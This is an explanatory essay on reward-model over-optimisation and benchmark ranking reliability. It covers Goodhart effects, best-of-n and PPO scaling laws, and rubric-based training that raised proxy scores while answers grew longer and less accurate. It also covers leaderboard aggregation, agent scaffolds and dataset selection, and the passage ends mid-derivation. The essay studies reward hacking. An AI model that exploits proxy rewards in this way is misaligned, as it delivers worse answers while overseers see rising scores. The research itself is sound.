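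Strong selection can fail even with light-tailed errors if the size of the errors depends on quality. In an example by Kwa and colleagues, true scores are normal with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The noise has a standard deviation of 2 for answers within one point of the average, and other answers have no noise. The proxy is right on average at every level of quality. But a true score of 10 is ten standard deviations above the average, while an average answer can get a proxy score of 10 with noise of only five standard deviations. Nearly all the highest proxy scores therefore go to mediocre answers, and strong selection brings the true score back to the average.

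Gui and colleagues show that when noise is normal and its width varies with the true reward, best-of-n drifts towards the level of true reward where the noise is widest. If the noise is widest for bad answers, best-of-n can end up worse than a random choice. This happened in their simulations, where the true reward fell by as much as 1.94 standard deviations from its peak. One proxy that failed had a rank accuracy of 83%, higher than many reward models achieve on human preferences.

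### Gao and colleagues' experiment

Collecting enough human judgements to measure over-optimisation would be very expensive, so in 2022 Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. They treated its judgements as the truth and had it label 100,000 pairs of answers. They then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, and optimised a GPT-3 policy against each proxy using best-of-n and PPO. Most of the PPO runs had no KL penalty.

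With both methods, the true reward rose and then fell while the proxy reward kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these curves fit the gain in true reward:

best-of-n: d × (α − βd)

PPO: d × (α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. For PPO, it returns to zero at 2.7 times the peak distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000, where it still predicted the true reward well.

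Gao and colleagues explain the two constants, α and β, using David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's classification of Goodhart effects. A regressional effect comes from noise. As in the normal model, part of the gain in proxy score is luck, so the true reward rises more slowly than the proxy reward. Gao and colleagues link this effect to α. An extremal effect occurs when optimisation reaches answers unlike those in the training data, where the relationship between the proxy and the true reward no longer holds. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the reward model learns to score them higher, but beyond some point extra length doesn't improve an answer. Gao and colleagues expect extremal effects to cause most of the decline, which β describes.

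Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller policy's. Adding a penalty to PPO had the same effect on the true reward as stopping early, because the same divergence gave the same true reward with or without the penalty. PPO moved much further from the starting policy than best-of-n did for the same gain, so a KL divergence that is safe for one method may be too high or needlessly low for another.

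Ordinary tests did have some value. Gao and colleagues compared each reward model's loss on held-out preference pairs with the true reward of the answer it scored highest out of 1,000. They found weak evidence that reward models with the same loss led to similar true reward, regardless of model size and training data.

Kwa and colleagues find the decline puzzling. The reward models they tested looked light-tailed, and light-tailed errors should not cause a decline if they are independent of quality. They think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on quality, since the features that earn undeserved reward may also make answers worse. They also consider whether OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails than the open ones.

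Collecting new preferences during training should help, because the reward model then learns from the policy's current answers. If α and β stay constant and the policy covers the same total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the PPO formula gives an extra true reward of βd × log k. Each added stage therefore helps less, and going from two stages to four adds only as much as going from one to two. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports a similar pattern in experiments by Wolf and colleagues, where retraining slowed over-optimisation but brought smaller gains each time.

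### Repeats and revisions

Under the normal-noise model, pairwise accuracy determines the share of the proxy's gain that is real. Wen and colleagues calculated this relationship numerically and compared it with results from their ten reward models, using each in turn as the true reward. Some pairings deviated widely from it. With one model as the truth, the true reward hardly fell for any proxy as n grew, but with another it fell noticeably for nearly every proxy, even at similar accuracy. Wen and colleagues conclude that the first case is mostly regressional and that the second involves other Goodhart effects, which accuracy does not detect.

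Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how over-optimisation depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They treated the scores of a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward, trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and drew up to 8,192 answers per prompt. The highest true reward each proxy could reach grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A curve based on log M explained 99.0%, so the data do not clearly favour √(log M) over log M.

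The rule implies steeply diminishing returns. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises √(log M) by only 41%. In the theoretical model behind the rule, true rewards are normal with standard deviation σ, and no method can gain more than

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where K is the permitted KL divergence and p is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes log(1 + 2pM), a larger K cannot raise this limit, because the comparisons contain too little information to identify better answers. Aouad and colleagues also show that a method can come within a constant factor of the limit by using only the order of the answers it has compared, so in this model knowing the distances between answers would add little.

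The same rise and fall occurs with methods that Gao and colleagues did not use. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods such as DPO, which need no separate reward model, and finds that the PPO curve fits their win rates well. But a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, fits about equally well, so we can't tell from these data which formula is better.

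It also appears when a language model grades answers against a rubric, a list of explicit criteria. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the same rise and decay on tasks unlike those used in training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses rubrics that put 90% of their weight on things an answer should contain. Training raised the share of those criteria that answers met from 27.6% to 42.5%, but the share of "avoid this" criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers also became longer and made more incorrect claims, although the study does not establish that the uneven weighting caused this.

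A rising true score can hide a decline of this kind. *CriticHack* (2026) describes robot policies trained on a visual reward model whose overall task success rose while one kind of failure became more common. Gao and colleagues detected over-optimisation by checking for a falling true score, which would have missed this problem.

Gui and colleagues tested 13 current reward models in best-of-n on five sets of tasks, using Frick and colleagues' public dataset of answers, with 32 answers per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task set, the top eighth of the ranking was no worse than the average answer. The six failures were all in coding. Eurus-RM-7B did best with two answers to choose from, and its share of correct programs was 5.9 percentage points lower with 32. Three other models, including one with 340 billion parameters, lowered the share of correct programs as soon as they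 had more than one answer to choose from, and lost 7.6 to 17.1 points.

Gui and colleagues measured the quality of the top eighth on half of the data and used it to predict where a lower n would help on the other half. This measure separated the cases that benefited from those that did not 98% of the time, and ordinary rank accuracy did so 97% of the time. So in this dataset, reward models that failed at the top also ranked poorly overall. The comparison is imprecise because only nine of the 130 cases benefited, and 32 answers per prompt are too few to show a fault in the top 0.1%.

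### Would testing for score error help?

Measuring how close a proxy's scores are to the true ones can miss a serious fault, just as measuring pairwise accuracy can. Fluri, Lang and colleagues proved in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024) that a learned reward can have a small expected error on its training distribution and still lead to large regret.

A simple example shows why, and that ranking error has the same weakness. Suppose true rewards run from 0 to 1 and worthless answers make up a share δ of the test distribution. A proxy gives every other answer its exact true reward but scores the worthless ones just above 1. Its absolute error is about δ, and it misorders at most about 2δ of the pairs. If δ is 0.001, the error is about 0.001 and the pairwise accuracy is at least 99.8%. Yet the policy that maximises the proxy gives only worthless answers, so its regret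 is 1, the largest possible. Language models can produce so many different answers that any test distribution must give most of them almost no probability.

A penalty for moving away from the starting policy helps only if that policy already gives good answers often enough. Suppose that 99.89% of its answers have true rewards close to 0.5, 0.01% are excellent and have a true reward of 1, and 0.1% are worthless but have a proxy reward of 1. With β set to 0.05, the policy that maximises the penalised proxy objective gives worthless answers 87% of the time, and the average true reward falls from 0.5 to 0.11. If 10% of the starting policy's answers were excellent, rather than 0.01%, the optimised policy would give worthless answers only 1% of the time.

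Theorists call this condition coverage. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that when n is small, any rule for choosing among the sampled answers can lose more as the reward model's mean squared error grows and as coverage worsens. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) shows that in the worst case no learning method can avoid this dependence on coverage. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) cites a result that, for a fixed mean squared error, the worst-case regret of best-of-n also grows with n, at least as fast as √n up to logarithmic factors. But however bad the reward model is, it scores the chosen answer above a random answer n/(n + 1) of the time, which is 94% for best-of-16.

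These results concern optimisers that find the faulty answers. The analysis by Shang and colleagues implies that a short run of policy gradient may never find them if they are rare enough at the start. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that performance depends on accuracy among high-quality answers, not on average error over all answers. That is a reason for developers to change which answers they test the proxy on, whichever measure they use.

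The two measures differ when a few errors are enormous. If one answer in 1,000 has a bonus of 5,000 points, average absolute error rises by 5 points. Pairwise accuracy falls by 0.1 percentage points, the same as it would with a much smaller bonus that still put the answer on top. A test of score error can therefore reveal a heavy tail that a ranking test misses, if the sample includes one of these answers.

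Developers can also limit the damage without improving the ranking. If they use an increasing transformation to map all proxy rewards into a fixed range, best-of-n picks the same answers, but a policy can no longer earn a huge average reward from a few extreme answers. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart, but they warn against limiting rewards when the true reward is itself heavy-tailed. For example, a stock-trading agent trained on clipped profits would get no extra reward for making its largest gains larger or its largest losses smaller beyond the clipping limits.

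## Do benchmark rankings hold when benchmark scores do not?

In image recognition, benchmark rankings have held up well even where the scores have not. Rankings of language models are less dependable, because some developers prepare their models for a given test more than others do, and because many leaderboards combine several tests into one ranking.

Moritz Hardt, who studies benchmarks at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, argues that the "primary scientific export" of benchmarks is model rankings rather than scores. A model's accuracy on one dataset rarely matches its accuracy on another, even a similar one, but whichever of two models does better on the first dataset usually does better on the second. If Hardt is right, someone choosing a model should care about a benchmark's Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree, and can largely ignore its absolute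 error.

### New images, nearly the same order

Throughout the 2010s, researchers compared image-recognition models on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They tested on the same public images for years, so their models might have become fitted to those images. To check this, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a second test set of 10,000 images for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They collected photographs from the same website and roughly the same period as the originals, and gave paid workers the original labelling instructions. They also built a new test set for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny images in ten categories.

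Every model scored lower on the new images. On ImageNet, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, and the best model went from 83% to 72%. Yet the order hardly changed, and two straight lines describe the results well:

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%

CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7%

If models' old and new scores lie exactly on a line with a positive slope, the models keep their order. ImageNet models with old accuracies of 80% and 70% would get about 69% and 58% on the new images. The old scores overstate accuracy on the new images by more than 11 points, but the better model still leads, and its lead grows from 10 points to about 11.

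The slopes also help to explain the drop. The newest models lost the least accuracy. If years of tuning had fitted the models to the old images, the newest would have lost the most, because they came after the most tuning. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest of the images they had collected, the accuracies returned almost exactly to their original levels.

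Those images closely resembled the old ones, so the experiment can't show whether the ranking would hold under a bigger change. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, made a dataset the same size as ImageNet but as different from it as they could manage. They chose 1,000 categories that do not occur in ImageNet and selected web pictures for them by caption alone, with no human check. They then trained nine well-known architectures, from AlexNet (2012) to recent designs, on the new dataset from scratch.

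The nine architectures ranked in the same order on ImageNot as on ImageNet. Accuracy ranged from 57% to 85% on ImageNet and from about 40% to 60% on ImageNot, so on both datasets the best architecture was about one and a half times as accurate as AlexNet, the worst. Salaudeen and Hardt knew which order to expect and could have kept tuning any architecture that ranked too low until the order matched. To prevent this, they gave every architecture the same tuning budget and widened the search only when some model failed to train at all.

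A random order would match this well only once in 362,880 tries. But the nine architectures are milestones from a decade of fast progress, and several gaps between them are wide, so the experiment is weaker evidence about close competitors. When Salaudeen and Hardt trained the same architectures on CIFAR-10, the error bars of most of the best ones overlapped. They also cite earlier work by Kornblith and colleagues in which ImageNet rankings did not fully hold on some small, older datasets, although the correlation was still strong.

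ImageNot's captions often mislabel the pictures, which lowers the measured accuracy but need not disturb the order. Suppose a test has two possible answers and a random 20% of its labels are wrong. A model with true accuracy a then agrees with the label on 80% of the questions it gets right and on 20% of those it gets wrong, so

measured accuracy = 0.8a + 0.2(1 − a) = 0.2 + 0.6a

Label errors can turn true accuracies of 90% and 80% into measured accuracies of 74% and 68%. The better model stays ahead, but its lead shrinks, so the test needs more questions to detect it. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes a proof that, when annotators are unreliable, benchmarks do best with only one label per example. This reasoning holds only if the errors affect all models equally. If one of the competing models had written the labels, its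 mistakes would count as correct answers.

### What a ranking claim assumes

In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) set out the conditions for drawing conclusions from benchmark results. They borrow from validity theory, the part of psychology concerned with what testers can justifiably conclude from test scores. In their scheme, measurements support a conclusion only together with explicit assumptions, so a researcher should state the conclusion, list the assumptions it needs, look for evidence on each, and narrow the conclusion if the evidence is weak.

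The most modest conclusion to draw from a benchmark score is that the model would do about as well on more questions of the same kind. This conclusion holds if there are many test questions, and they are independent of the models and drawn at random from a single population. Both the scores and the comparisons between models are then good estimates, so rankings have no special advantage.

The advantage appears when researchers want to conclude something wider, such as that a model is better at recognising images in general. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that this takes two more steps, from ImageNet to other image-classification problems and from those problems to the broader ability. Each step needs its own assumptions. A simple way to compare the assumptions behind scores and rankings is to split a score into three parts:

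score of a model on a test = model's ability + easiness of the test + fit between model and test

We can carry a score over to another test only if we assume that the two tests are equally easy. Recht and colleagues showed that this assumption can fail even when researchers try hard to copy a test. Rankings don't depend on it, because a test's easiness is the same for every model and cancels when we compare two of them. For rankings, we have to assume only that differences in fit are small compared with differences in ability. This seems to have been true for the ImageNet architectures.

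### Models that have prepared for the test

Language models can differ greatly in how well they fit a benchmark. All the ImageNet competitors could train on the same images, and Salaudeen and Hardt retrained every architecture on ImageNot. Language-model developers, however, each choose their own training data, and outsiders seldom know what is in it. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) uses "training on the test task" to mean including data relevant to a benchmark's task in early training. Unlike training on the test questions themselves, this is not cheating. But a weaker model whose developer included more such data can outscore a stronger one, just as a student who crammed for an exam can beat a better student who did not.

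In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) propose preparing every model equally before testing it. For each of 24 benchmarks, they fine-tuned 61 models on the same training set of up to 50,000 examples, then tested the resulting 1,464 models on the benchmarks they were tuned for. They also tested the original models without fine-tuning, and used Kendall's tau to measure how closely the rankings from different benchmarks agreed.

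| Rankings compared | Tau, tested directly | Tau, after equal preparation |
|---|---|---|
| All 276 pairs of benchmarks, average | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| NQ-Open (factual questions) and each other benchmark, average | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| Two maths benchmarks | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Language-understanding benchmarks, average | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Benchmarks and perplexity on new text, average | 0.48 | 0.74 |

Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.52 means that two benchmarks put 24% of pairs of models in opposite orders. Equal preparation halved this to 12% and raised agreement for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Before preparation, two benchmarks for the same skill could disagree about as much as benchmarks for different skills, so a developer could not have solved the problem by picking a benchmark close to the intended use.

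Fine-tuning might have created this agreement instead of revealing an existing order. The perplexity results in the last row of the table help check this. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and Zhang and colleagues measured it on writing from 2025, which none of the models could have seen in training. For models without instruction tuning, perplexity before any preparation predicted the benchmark rankings after preparation with an average tau of 0.78. Fine-tuning on a benchmark can't have produced that agreement, because perplexity was measured beforehand. For instruction-tuned models, the average tau was only 0.51, which Zhang and colleagues explain by saying that instruction tuning makes perplexity a poor guide.

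The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and any fair test should rank the largest above the smallest. Agreement would probably be lower among models of similar size, which people usually have to choose between. The results may also make the method look better than it is because Zhang and colleagues left out six benchmarks on which fine-tuning gave odd results, such as failing to improve more than a fifth of the models.

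Equal preparation also ranks models by how good they become with training, which suits a company that plans to adapt a model. Someone who will use a model as it comes should want the better-prepared one, and can best find it by testing models directly on the intended task.

Many benchmarks have no training set, and the choice of a substitute affects the score. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one maths model on 1,000 examples from each of several datasets, and its accuracy on the same test varied by over 16 points depending on the dataset. Their own method needs only one labelled example, which they use in reinforcement learning to teach the model the task's format. They then have the model answer each benchmark question many times, without showing it the correct answer, and reward it for agreeing with its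 own most common answer.

Wang and Heckel compared model rankings on two maths benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA. The rankings clearly conflicted under direct testing but became much more alike after their treatment. Rankings on GSM8K and a close variant of it agreed both before and after the treatment. Because the models train on the same questions they later answer, Wang and Heckel also trained them on half of a test and scored them on the other half. The results for the two halves were nearly the same.

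The treatment also nearly eliminated a large gap between Qwen2.5-Math-7B and versions of it that other researchers had fine-tuned for reasoning. Before the treatment, those versions led the original model by about 27 points on average. Wang and Heckel take this to mean that much of the apparent gain came from familiarity with the task rather than better reasoning. Another possible reading is that the original model caught up because the treatment gave it training it had lacked. Under either reading, the gap was real for anyone using the models without the treatment. A version trained on the outputs of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, kept part of its lead.

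Hardt's proposal may also change how developers behave. *Leaderboard Incentives* (2026) treats a leaderboard as a game in which each developer decides how much to train for the test. It proves that current benchmarks lead to games with no Nash equilibrium, meaning that whatever the developers choose, at least one of them could do better by changing strategy alone. If the organisers tune every model before the test, the game has exactly one equilibrium under mild conditions, and in that equilibrium the leaderboard ranks the models by their underlying quality.

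### The same questions in a different format

A model's preparation for a benchmark can be as narrow as familiarity with its format. In *When Benchmarks are Targets*, Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) tested 11 language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions in 57 subjects. They kept the questions but changed details such as the order of the answer choices, the symbols that label them and how a model's answer was read off. Some of these changes moved models by up to eight places in the ranking.

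In one experiment, researchers shuffled the answer choices in three subjects they had checked by hand. Yi-6B fell from 41.3% to 33.0%, while Llama 2 13B Chat rose from 31.6% to 37.6%. By the published accuracies, 12 of the 55 pairs of models swapped places and one pair tied, which gives a Kendall's tau of about 0.55. The two strongest models, Yi-34B and Llama 2 70B, stayed first and second.

The three subjects have only about 300 questions in total, and a model that guesses among four choices gets 25%. Most of these models scored below 42%, so they must have been guessing often, and shuffling the choices changes which guesses are correct. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the changes on the full test. Yi-6B fell from third place to seventh or eighth when Alzahrani and colleagues replaced the letters A to D with rare symbols or showed the model one answer at a time. Mistral 7B, a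 model of similar size, never moved more than two places. Alzahrani and colleagues suspect that some models had overfitted to the usual format, but they could not check because the training data were not public.

### One ranking from many tests

ImageNet set a single task, so accuracy on it was enough to rank models. Language models can attempt almost any task, and leaderboards usually combine results from several. Hardt compares this to an election in which each task is a voter that ranks the models. Voting theory shows that every method of combining such rankings has faults. Hardt concludes that the more a benchmark's tasks differ, the more its overall ranking responds to changes that should be irrelevant, such as adding weak models to the list.

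Weak models can affect how a leaderboard ranks stronger ones. Suppose a leaderboard orders models by their average rank over three tasks. Model A beats model B on the first two tasks and loses on the third, so A leads. Then two weaker models, C and D, join. They come last on the first two tasks but beat A on the third.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average rank | Average rank before C and D joined |
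|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2.00 | 1.33 |
| Model B | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Model C | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.67 | – |
| Model D | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.67 | – |

B now leads, although neither A nor B has answered a single question differently.

A leaderboard can avoid this by averaging scores instead of ranks, but then the ranking depends on the gaps between scores. Suppose A scores 90 and 50 on two tests and B scores 80 and 58, so A leads by 70 to 69 on average. If a remake of the second test stretched the gaps between scores by a factor of 1.69, as the remade CIFAR-10 did, B's lead on it would grow from 8 points to 13.5, more than A's lead of 10 on the first. B would then come first overall, though each test still ranked the two models as before. The same problem arises when developers compare policies by their average reward. A composite ranking therefore can't be more trustworthy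 than the scores the way a single benchmark's ranking can.

*BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) examines the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked 4,576 models by their average on six benchmarks. Two of the six, BBH and MMLU-Pro, rank the models almost identically, with a Spearman correlation of 0.96, so dropping MMLU-Pro should lose very little information. The ranking without it has a Kendall's tau of 0.946 with the original, but the leading model falls to fourth place.

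With this many models, many can change rank even when tau is high. A tau of 0.946 means that 2.7% of pairs change order. The 4,576 models form about 10.5 million pairs, so roughly 280,000 are reversed. Sha and Zhao found that 1,477 models moved by more than 100 places, though nine of the top ten stayed in the top ten.

They also kept all six benchmarks and varied the weights at random 10,000 times. The table shows how often the leader under equal weights lost first place.

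| How the random weights varied | Share of draws with a different leader |
|---|---|
| Close to equal | 12% |
| Moderately | 19% |
| All possible weightings equally likely | 38% |
| Mostly on one or two benchmarks | 63% |

The 38% figure involves quite large changes to the weights, because a typical draw of this kind puts about 40% of the weight on a single benchmark. But no principle requires equal weights, and counting both BBH and MMLU-Pro already gives double weight to whatever they share. In the 10,000 draws, 23 models came first at least once.

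Sha and Zhao also derive a limit on how well an average can represent two tests that disagree. If the scores on two tests have correlation ρ, no weighted average with positive weights can have a correlation above

√((1 + ρ)/2)

with both of them. For a correlation of 0.96 the limit is 0.99, so almost nothing is lost. Among 188 well-known models, scores on a maths benchmark and on MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, had a correlation of −0.64, which lowers the limit to 0.42. Across all 4,576 models, the correlation was about +0.5 and the limit about 0.87. Sha and Zhao explain most of the difference by size: large models beat small ones on both tests, but the smaller group has a different mix of sizes. A composite that ranks a wide range of models sensibly may thus be a poor guide to a shortlist.

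### Separating errors of order from errors of level

An AI agent's score also depends on its scaffold, the software that gives a language model tools, keeps track of the task and turns the model's outputs into actions, such as clicking on a web page or running a program. The same model can score very differently in two scaffolds. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) analysed almost 30,000 attempts at tasks by 54 models in 13 scaffolds, across the nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard.

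They used generalizability theory, a method from educational testing that divides the variation in scores among its sources. In simplified form, the result of one attempt is a sum:

result = average + model + scaffold + task + (model × scaffold) + (model × task) + (scaffold × task) + remainder

The model term is how much better or worse than average a model is everywhere. The model × scaffold term is how much a model gains or loses from working in a particular scaffold, beyond what other models gain or lose from it. The remaining products work in the same way. Each term has a variance, V, and averaging over more tasks or scaffolds reduces the variances that involve them. With T tasks and S scaffolds,

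error in the order = V(model × scaffold)/S + V(model × task)/T + V(remainder)/(S × T)

error in the level = V(scaffold)/S + V(task)/T + V(scaffold × task)/(S × T)

The error in the level shifts all models together, so it doesn't affect their order. Reliability is the share of the total variance that comes from the models, and it has two versions:

relative reliability = V(model) / (V(model) + error in the order)

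absolute reliability = V(model) / (V(model) + error in the order + error in the level)

Relative reliability applies to rankings, while absolute reliability applies to the scores themselves, such as when a regulator checks whether a model passes a fixed threshold. Absolute reliability is never higher than relative reliability, because it is calculated from the same errors plus others.

GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants with 165 tasks and two scaffolds, shows how much rankings and scores can differ in reliability. The table uses the variance shares that Hardy and colleagues estimated for individual pass-or-fail results.

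| Source of variation | Share of variance | Left after averaging | What it disturbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 2.0% | 2.0% | Nothing: this is what the test should measure |
| Model × scaffold | 3.9% | 1.95% | Order and level |
| Model × task | 5.1% | 0.03% | Order and level |
| Remainder | 28.6% | 0.09% | Order and level |
| Scaffold | 47.1% | 23.6% | Level only |
| Task | 11.3% | 0.07% | Level only |
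| Scaffold × task | 2.0% | 0.01% | Level only |

These shares give a relative reliability of 0.49 (2.0/4.07) and an absolute reliability of 0.07 (2.0/27.7). Nearly all of the difference comes from the scaffolds. Adding tasks would barely raise either figure, because the two largest errors shrink only when testers add scaffolds.

Hardy and colleagues also report that absolute reliability was lower than relative reliability on all nine benchmarks and near zero on several. They present this part of their analysis as an illustration, and the numbers depend heavily on the method of estimation. Two scaffolds are too few to show how much scaffolds vary in general. They also publish a more conventional estimate, which puts the scaffold share for GAIA at 4.1% instead of 47.1%. With that estimate, GAIA's relative reliability stays at 0.49, but its absolute reliability becomes 0.36. GAIA's scores therefore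 appear less reliable than its rankings, but the data give much weaker support for any particular estimate of the scores' reliability.

For rankings, Hardy and colleagues used a version of the method designed for pass-or-fail results. They calculated relative reliability for complete systems, each a model in a particular scaffold, and for models alone, whatever the scaffold. This reliability equals the squared correlation between measured and true differences, so if both are normally distributed, the formula used earlier for noisy reward models converts it into pairwise accuracy.

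| Candidates | Relative reliability on the nine benchmarks | Approximate pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Complete systems | 0.935 to 0.994 | 92% to 98% |
| Models alone | 0.148 to 0.841 | 63% to 87% |

A company that will deploy a system exactly as tested can trust the ranking, because a model's good fit with its scaffold is part of what the company is buying. A researcher who wants to know which model is better in general must treat that fit as error, and on some benchmarks the ranking of models is then little better than chance. Online-Mind2Web has the lowest reliability, and an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise it only from 0.148 to 0.153.

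Spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks, instead of putting them all in one, would raise the projected reliability of model rankings from about 0.44 to 0.75. Averaging over varied benchmarks cancels more of the advantages that models have on a single benchmark, so it gives a better estimate of how well they perform across tasks. This is compatible with Hardt's warning about diverse tasks, because the order of close competitors can still depend on the choice of benchmarks and weights. When Hardy and colleagues repeatedly drew 15 tasks from each benchmark, the resulting rankings had an average Spearman correlation of 0.93 with the full ranking, but the top model differed in 17% of the draws.

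### Are the reversals only between near-ties?

Defenders of rankings can reply that most reversals involve models that were almost equal to begin with, so picking the wrong one makes little difference. On the remade ImageNet test set, for example, the model that ranked first on the old images, with 82.9%, dropped to third, and the model that ranked fourth, with 82.5%, rose to first. Both scored 72.2% on the new images. This reversal counts as an error in tau, but the regret is practically zero, and a tester could have called the two models tied.

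The same reply probably applies to much of the movement on the Open LLM Leaderboard. When thousands of models share a narrow range of scores, a small change in score can move a model 100 places. The former leader was still in the top four. Hardy and colleagues also found that for many pairs of neighbouring models on the agent leaderboard, the probability that one is truly better than the other is close to one half.

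However, even if this reply is right, a leaderboard often can't identify the best model, which is what many people consult it for. The reply also doesn't explain several of the results above. In Alzahrani and colleagues' shuffling experiment, only four of the 12 pairs that swapped places had started within 3 points of each other, and the other eight had started 3.4 to 9.7 points apart. Zhang and colleagues' comparison of two question-answering benchmarks showed only statistically significant changes of order, and the rankings from direct testing still conflicted substantially. The lead that Wang and Heckel saw vanish was 27 points, which is too large to be a near-tie.

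Scaffolds can reverse large differences too. Hardy and colleagues estimated how closely the rankings from two randomly chosen scaffolds would agree on the same models and tasks. The estimates ranged from 0.15 to 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement. With so few scaffolds, the true value for the lowest estimate could be anywhere from almost 0 to 0.58. Even at 0.58, a new scaffold could easily change which model looks best.

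Models with nearly equal average scores can also differ widely on the task a particular user cares about. The model that led the Open LLM Leaderboard when its benchmarks were weighted equally ranked 441st on the maths benchmark. Someone who chose it for maths would have missed hundreds of models that scored higher, however small the gaps at the top of the overall ranking.

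## Is it easier to predict which option wins than to predict its score?

Predicting which of two options will win is usually easier than predicting either one's score, because errors that affect both equally cancel out. But the winner is hard to predict when the options are nearly equal, and small experiments predict the wrong winner when one option overtakes the other at larger sizes.

Developers can compare the two tests directly when they choose training data. A developer with several possible datasets can use small models to predict the score a large model would get after training on each one, or only to predict which dataset would give the highest score.

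### Two procedures

The simpler procedure is to rank the datasets at a single model size. The developer trains one small model on each dataset, keeps everything else the same, and chooses the dataset whose model does best on the benchmarks.

The other procedure uses a scaling law, a formula for how performance changes with the amount of computation spent on training. For each dataset, the developer takes four steps:

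1. Train models of at least three sizes, and record each one's accuracy on the benchmark and its loss, which is lower when the model gives the correct answers a higher probability.
2. Fit a curve from computation C to loss L: L = A/C^α + E. The constant E is the loss that would remain however large the model became.
3. Fit an S-shaped curve from loss to accuracy: accuracy = a/(1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b.
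4. Put the large run's computation into the first curve, and the resulting loss into the second.

Suppose the fitted curves for a dataset are L = 0.8/C^0.2 + 0.6 and accuracy = 0.75/(1 + e^(5(L − 0.8))) + 0.25, where L is the loss and C is the size of a run relative to the smallest one. For a run 1,000 times as large as the smallest, the first curve gives a loss of 0.80, and the second converts that loss to an accuracy of 62%. The developer does this for every dataset and chooses the one with the highest forecast accuracy.

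### Twenty-five datasets

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tried both procedures on 25 datasets that differed in their sources, filtering and removal of duplicates. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each dataset. For each pair of datasets, they defined the true winner as the one whose 1-billion-parameter models had the higher accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks, averaged over three training runs.

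The main measure is decision accuracy, the share of dataset pairs for which a small experiment picks the same winner as the full-scale one. This is pairwise accuracy applied to datasets. Ranking the datasets with 150-million-parameter models gave a decision accuracy of about 80%, so about 60 of the 300 pairs were wrong, which corresponds to a Kendall's tau of about 0.6. By the usual estimate, training each small model took about 2% of the computation needed to train a 1-billion-parameter model.

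None of the eight scaling-law methods that Magnusson and colleagues tried led to better decisions than single-size ranking for the same amount of computation. The default method, described above, missed the true accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average when they fitted it to every size below 1 billion parameters. Training all those smaller models takes nearly 80% as much computation as the large run. The most accurate variant cut the error to 2.6 points but did not lead to substantially better decisions.

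Single-size ranking improved with more computation, by a similar amount for each tenfold increase. The computation needed varied greatly by benchmark. ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, separated good datasets from bad ones at about a hundred-thousandth of the full computation. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, was almost useless until the models being compared were partly trained versions of the large ones.

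Some of the wrong pairs may be impossible to predict. For some datasets, accuracy on most tasks had a standard deviation of up to 2 points across repeated 1-billion-parameter runs. Averaging three runs reduces this variation but doesn't remove it, so when two datasets are close, which one counts as the true winner can depend on chance.

### Why errors cancel

Suppose each forecast contains a shared error, which is the same for every dataset, and an error of its own. Then

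forecast for A − forecast for B = true gap + (A's own error − B's own error)

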